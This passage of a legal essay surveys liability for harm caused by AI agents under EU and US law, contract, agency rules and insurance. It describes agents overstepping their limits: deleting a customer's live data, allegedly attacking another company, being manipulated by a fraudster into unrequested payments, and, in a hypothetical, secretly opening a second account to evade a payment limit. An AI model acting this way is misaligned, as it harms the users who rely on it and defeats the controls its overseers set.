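The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, change and redistribute. Putting it in an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. A hobbyist who publishes a free and open-source agent is therefore not liable under the Directive if the agent deletes a stranger's photos.

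Software supplied free of charge can still fall outside the exclusion, because a company can supply a product for free in the course of its business. One example in the recitals is software supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Models with downloadable parameters are harder to classify. Some licences forbid certain uses, so people are not free to use the model as they like. It is also unclear whether publishing the parameters amounts to sharing the source code when the developer keeps the training data and training program secret. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service is probably acting commercially anyway, whereas a university that publishes a model for research is much more likely to benefit from the exclusion.

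If a consumer installs the hobbyist's agent herself and connects it to a commercial model, she can sue the model's provider only if the model itself is defective. If every part comes from hobbyists, nobody is liable under the Directive.

### What contract and national fault law still offer

The Directive does not affect claims under contract or national fault law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. National law therefore still governs most of the losses that the Directive excludes.

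A company that loses its data usually has its best claim under its contract with the supplier. Lemkin was a Replit customer, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that he was to receive compensation. But suppliers often cap their liability in their terms, and national law may uphold the cap between businesses. Consumers are better protected against unfair terms. If the agent does not work as it should, EU law on digital services also entitles them to a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, but it leaves damages mostly to national law.

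Contracts also tend to bind only the parties to them. The traveller who lost a booking has a contract with the rental business, the rental business has one with PocketOS, and PocketOS has contracts with Railway and Cursor's maker. The traveller may recover the extra cost from the rental business, but each company further up the supply chain can rely on its own liability cap, so a company in the middle may have to bear most of the loss.

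A fault claim needs no contract, but the claimant has to prove carelessness without the help of the Directive's presumptions. The obvious argument in the Replit case would be that a careful company does not give an experimental agent direct access to live data. In the GPT-4o case, the claimant would argue that a careful company investigates when its own testers are uneasy.

Countries differ on which losses a fault claim covers. French law in principle compensates any damage caused by a person's fault, including pure economic loss. The main German provision protects specific interests such as health and property, so an investor whose AI agent sent his bitcoins to the wrong address would find it harder to claim in Germany.

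Public authorities can act where individual claims are difficult. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked another company, Hugging Face.

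## Proposals for agents: fault, strict liability, agency rules and insurance

A joinery company with six employees lets a software agent read its email and pay its suppliers. A software company built the agent on another company's model. A fraudster emails an offer of cheap oak boards. The agent orders €40,000 worth, which nobody at the joinery company asked for, and pays in advance. The boards never arrive, and the fraudster disappears.

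The joinery's bank will probably refuse a refund, because the joinery authorised the agent to make payments. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss either, because the joinery is a company and the loss is purely economic. The joinery can still claim under its contract with the agent's builder, but if the contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees, say €600, the joinery bears the other €39,400. Legislators and scholars have proposed several other ways to divide such losses.

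| Proposal | What the joinery must prove | Who bears the €40,000 | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault with presumed causation (EU, 2022) | Carelessness by the builder or the model's provider | The careless company, otherwise the joinery | Builders take the precautions that courts expect |
| Strict liability for operators (European Parliament, 2020) | It has no claim, because it is itself an operator | The joinery | Operators limit the harm their agents can do to others |
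| Strict liability for high-risk systems (study for the Parliament, 2025) | That the agent is high-risk and caused the loss | Probably the joinery, because the agent is not high-risk | Providers make high-risk systems safer or stop selling them |
| Federal product liability (US bill, 2025) | It probably cannot sue, but an attorney general could | The developer, if an attorney general wins compensation | Developers improve design and warnings |
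| Objective standards for agents (2024) | That a reasonable human buyer would not have placed the order | The builder, if the court holds it responsible for the agent's conduct | Builders match the care of a competent employee |
| Agency law (2025) | That the agent had no authority, real or apparent | The joinery, if the seller is honest | Users restrict their agents' authority |
| Strict liability with punitive damages (2024) | That a dangerous AI system caused the loss | The developer | Developers reduce risks too large to insure |

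### Presumed causation: the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept fault as the basis of a claim but made causation easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* notes that it would also have let courts request evidence from AI providers. To benefit from the presumption, a claimant had to establish that:

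- the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did or failed to do
- the system's action or failure to act caused the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's behaviour, and the defendant could try to rebut that presumption. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The power to request evidence covered only high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to an ordinary purchasing agent.

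If the builder let the agent pay new suppliers without asking anyone, the joinery would have to persuade the court that a careful builder would have required confirmation. The presumption does not help with that. The joinery would hardly need it to prove causation either, because an employee who saw the request would obviously have stopped the payment. The presumption would be more useful if the builder had chosen the training data carelessly and nobody could tell whether better data would have made the agent distrust the offer.

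Under a fault rule, a builder saves nothing by taking more precautions than a court would require. Builders also have little reason to consider whether agents should pay strangers if courts already accept that they may do so.

The proposal covered only non-contractual claims, so it could have helped the joinery and outsiders harmed by an agent to claim against the model's provider, with which they have no contract. It would have done little for business customers claiming against a company they had a contract with. French law, for example, generally prevents a party to a contract from avoiding its limits by bringing a fault claim against the other party. Under that rule, the joinery's claim against the builder would still be subject to the €600 cap.

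The proposal also had opponents in the European Parliament, where the internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised EU regulation of AI, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025), but the Commission formally withdrew it that October.

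IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave another reason for the withdrawal, that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. This is a weak reason because, although the directive would have left most differences between national fault rules in place, the rules are at least as fragmented without it. According to the law firm Wiggin, Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech".

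### Strict liability for operators

In October 2020 the Parliament had asked the Commission for a stricter law. The Parliament's draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk AI systems pay for the harm those systems caused, even if the operators had been careful, unless the cause was force majeure. The draft distinguished between a "frontend" operator, who controls the system's use and benefits from it, and a "backend" operator, who continuously defines its features and supplies data and essential support. Both would have had to carry liability insurance.

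Even if its agent were high-risk, the joinery could not claim under this draft because the joinery is the frontend operator. The rule was meant to protect outsiders, and the draft's definition of an affected person excludes operators.

If a bookkeeping firm ran the agent and the agent paid the fraudster from clients' accounts, the clients could arguably claim. They would have to prove that the agent caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. The firm and the agent's builder could both be liable, so both would have a reason to limit what the agent can pay for.

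Some accidents cannot be prevented at reasonable cost. They cause losses under any liability rule, and at present customers bear most of these losses. Strict liability would make the builder pay for them, which opponents argue discourages innovation. If one customer in 1,000 loses €40,000 each year, a builder that pays for all the losses has to charge each customer about €40 more a year. If it cannot sell its agent at that price, the agent's benefits probably do not cover the losses it causes.

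A better objection is that exposure could be unlimited, since one faulty update can affect every customer at once. To limit it, the Parliament proposed capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or significant immaterial harm that leads to economic loss. If several people's claims from the same operation of a system exceeded the cap, each person would receive proportionately less. For example, if 100 clients of the bookkeeping firm each lost €40,000 in one operation, their losses would total €4 million and each would receive only €10,000. The amount each client received would therefore depend on whether a court treated the 100 payments as one operation or as separate operations.

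A client with a contractual claim against the operator would get nothing under the draft regulation for property losses below €500. Otherwise, contractual claims and claims under the regulation would coexist.

The Parliament's request was not binding. The Commission responded with the fault-based proposal of 2022, which provided for a later review of whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed. The planned review lapsed when the Commission withdrew the proposal.

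### One responsible operator for high-risk systems

In July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, revived the idea of strict liability, recommending it for high-risk systems with a single responsible operator. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems* reports that Bertolini found both the Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for these systems. Bertolini even considered the original AI Liability Directive worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

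When a single operator is responsible, the victim knows whom to sue, and one company can insure the whole risk and then recover part of the cost from its suppliers. If that operator is the builder, it pays for the joinery's loss without proof of fault, but if the joinery is itself the operator, it bears the loss.

However, a purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the joinery's loss would fall outside this regime. The Act's list of high-risk uses was written to protect safety and fundamental rights, and is a poor guide to which agents can lose the most money. A legislator could add agents that control bank accounts, but would then have to decide whether to include every automatic payment program. No legislative proposal based on the study appears to have followed by early December 2026.

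### American product claims after *Garcia*

A US court has treated an AI chatbot as a product for some purposes. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in the chats. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

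The ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead. Character.AI agreed in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. Because of the settlement, no jury tested the evidence in her case, and other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

The joinery would gain little from *Garcia*, because American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law. This "economic loss rule" makes sense for large companies that negotiate their contracts, but a joinery that accepts a software company's standard terms has no real chance to negotiate.

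The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability rules for AI. The senators' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that makes or facilitates "actions", so the bill would cover agents. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, and a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers, which might help a customer whose contract sets a very low liability cap.

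According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the proposed legislation would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue. A sole trader might therefore be able to sue, but the joinery is a company and would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act. Attorneys general are more likely to take up a fault that affects thousands of customers than a single fraudulent order.

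*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Supporters can reply that a developer would often escape liability by showing reasonable care. They can also reply that developers already face many different state laws, but this reply is weak. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so it would add a federal layer on top of most state rules. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, which is unfair to developers who could not have known the rules.

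PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "Introduced" in August 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Standards for agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on intent. Suppose the joinery's agent invents a large customer order to get credit from a timber merchant. A human buyer who did this would have committed fraud, but it is doubtful whether software can intend to deceive.

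In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should either presume that AI software intends the foreseeable results of its actions or apply objective standards of conduct. The people and companies that design and use the software would be responsible for meeting those standards, and would not owe a lower duty of care just because they had replaced a human agent with an AI one.

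In the oak boards case, a court would ask what a reasonable buyer would have done. A competent employee would not spend €40,000 with an unknown seller on timber nobody had requested. The joinery would not need to find the engineering mistake behind the order, but it would have to show that the builder, rather than the joinery, was responsible for the agent's conduct.

Comparing an agent with a human is difficult when the agent makes fewer mistakes but they are ones no human would make. Suppose a human buyer places one bad order in 1,000 and the agent one in 10,000. If the court judges each order separately, the builder is liable despite the agent's better record, but if it judges the overall record, the joinery gets nothing. Judging each order is closer to how courts treat people, since a driver with an excellent record still pays for a careless accident. It could discourage companies from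 switching to the safer agent, but if each bad order costs the same, the builder would pay only a tenth of what the human's mistakes cost.

### What agency law can and cannot do

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses it and the economics of principals and agents to identify familiar problems. The agent may know more than its principal, needs discretion to be useful, and may not act loyally. Kolt argues that the usual remedies work less well for AI than for a human employee, whom an employer can offer a bonus or threaten with dismissal, and whose work can be checked at human speed.

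Suppose the fraudster instead tricks the agent into ordering €40,000 of real oak from an honest merchant and having it delivered to the fraudster's address. Under ordinary agency principles, the joinery would have to pay the merchant if it had given the agent authority to buy timber, or had led the merchant to believe that it had. A human agent who exceeded his authority might then owe the joinery compensation, but software has no money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of agency law, therefore treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents.

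This encourages the joinery to restrict the agent's authority, but it gives the builder no reason to improve the agent. Kolt recognises that agency law is insufficient and proposes inclusivity, visibility and liability as principles for governing agents. Visibility means, for example, that others can identify an agent and trace what it did.

Companies have begun to sell tools for this. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) describes a product from the identity-checking company Shufti that links an agent to its owner and compares each action with what the owner approved. In the company's own example, an agent allowed to make payments up to $5,000 can still send $4,000 that the owner never intended to pay. A limit of €5,000 per payment would not prevent the joinery's loss if the agent could pay the fraudster eight times. A daily limit and confirmation for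 new payees would work much better.

### Punitive damages for losses too large to insure

Gabriel Weil is mainly concerned with much larger accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the prospect of paying compensation cannot deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it or its insurer to pay for. He proposes strict liability for dangerous AI systems, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases.

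An ordinary fraudulent order would probably not qualify. It might if the agent had secretly opened a second account to get around its payment limit, because a more powerful system with the same tendency could do far more damage. If a court expected one disaster costing $H$ for every $N$ incidents of this kind, it could set the punitive damages for each incident at

$$P = \frac{H}{N}$$

If a disaster would cost €50 billion and there are one million incidents, the developer would pay €50,000 per incident on top of the €40,000 in compensation. It would then bear the expected cost of the disaster in advance, while it can still pay and has time to fix the system.

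Nobody knows $N$ even approximately. If the court's estimate is ten times too high or too low, the right figure could be €500,000 or €5,000. A defender of the proposal can reply that awarding nothing also relies on an estimate, that the risk is zero. The reply is fair when there is good evidence of a danger, but it does not show that a jury can estimate that danger. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would probably rule out the €500,000 award. As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have adopted Weil's proposal on punitive damages or a general regime based on the ideas of Ayres and Balkin or Kolt.

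### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Any of these rules can fail if the liable company cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

The lawsuits against Character.AI were probably not the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. It would therefore have lost money even without the lawsuits, although it told the court that potential litigation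 liabilities had contributed to its problems.

In early December, a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has not yet approved the sales, and hearings are scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). People with unpaid claims would then normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid.

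A company with $50 million in assets can lose no more from a $500 million judgment than from a $50 million one, so the prospect of the larger judgment does not make it more careful. Two ways to deal with this are compulsory insurance and letting victims also sue a wealthier supplier, as the court allowed Garcia to try with Google.

### What insurers exclude and what they offer

Many American companies hold general liability insurance, which pays when they injure others or damage their property. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that these policies used to cover AI-related losses simply because nothing in them said otherwise. In January 2026 ISO, a Verisk business that drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

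- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation).
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a company's product liability cover.

A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. The exclusions do not affect the joinery's own loss, which is neither an injury nor property damage, but they could matter for robots. The definition of generative AI covers a trained model that can create "content or responses", which probably includes a humanoid run by a general-purpose model. The camera above the palletising cell is a less clear case, because its network outputs only "person" or "no person", though an insurer might still call that a response. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance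 Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions.

Cyber insurance is closer to the joinery's case. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. But most of these policies are written for security events, such as unauthorised access. The fraudster did not break into the joinery's systems, and the agent used access that the joinery had deliberately given it, so an insurer could refuse to pay.

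In November 2026 the American insurer Cowbell launched a policy aimed at this gap. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy can apply when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, and that it may cover direct transaction losses as well as claims by others. One of Cowbell's examples is an accounts agent that misreads approvals and pays for cancelled orders. The joinery's loss would probably qualify if the agent needed approval for the order or if the fraudster manipulated the agent. Only small and medium-sized American businesses can buy the policy, so a European joinery would need a similar product at home. According to Claims Journal, Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL provide other AI cover for risks such as underperforming models and false outputs.

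Insurers find these policies hard to price because they have few past claims and because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a one in 1,000 chance of losing €40,000 in a year. It expects ten losses a year, totalling €400,000, or €40 per firm before its own costs. If the losses are independent, €800,000 is enough to pay the claims in almost every year. Now suppose every firm uses the same agent, and once in 1,000 years a fraudster finds wording that fools every copy, losing each firm €40,000. The average annual loss is still €400,000, but in the bad year the insurer owes €400 million.

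The insurer can limit this risk by capping its total payout for any one model or by insuring users of several different models, but if claims exceed the cap, some customers will not be fully covered. Legislators who made insurance compulsory would have to accept such caps, provide a public guarantee for losses above them, or risk that no insurer offers the required policy.

Compulsory insurance could still make agents safer if premiums depend on how companies use them. Cowbell assesses how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply. If insurers charge less when an agent needs confirmation before paying a new payee, the joinery has a reason to switch that setting on and agent builders have a reason to provide it. The policy should also leave the joinery with part of any loss, because a fully insured company has little reason to check what its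 agent is buying.
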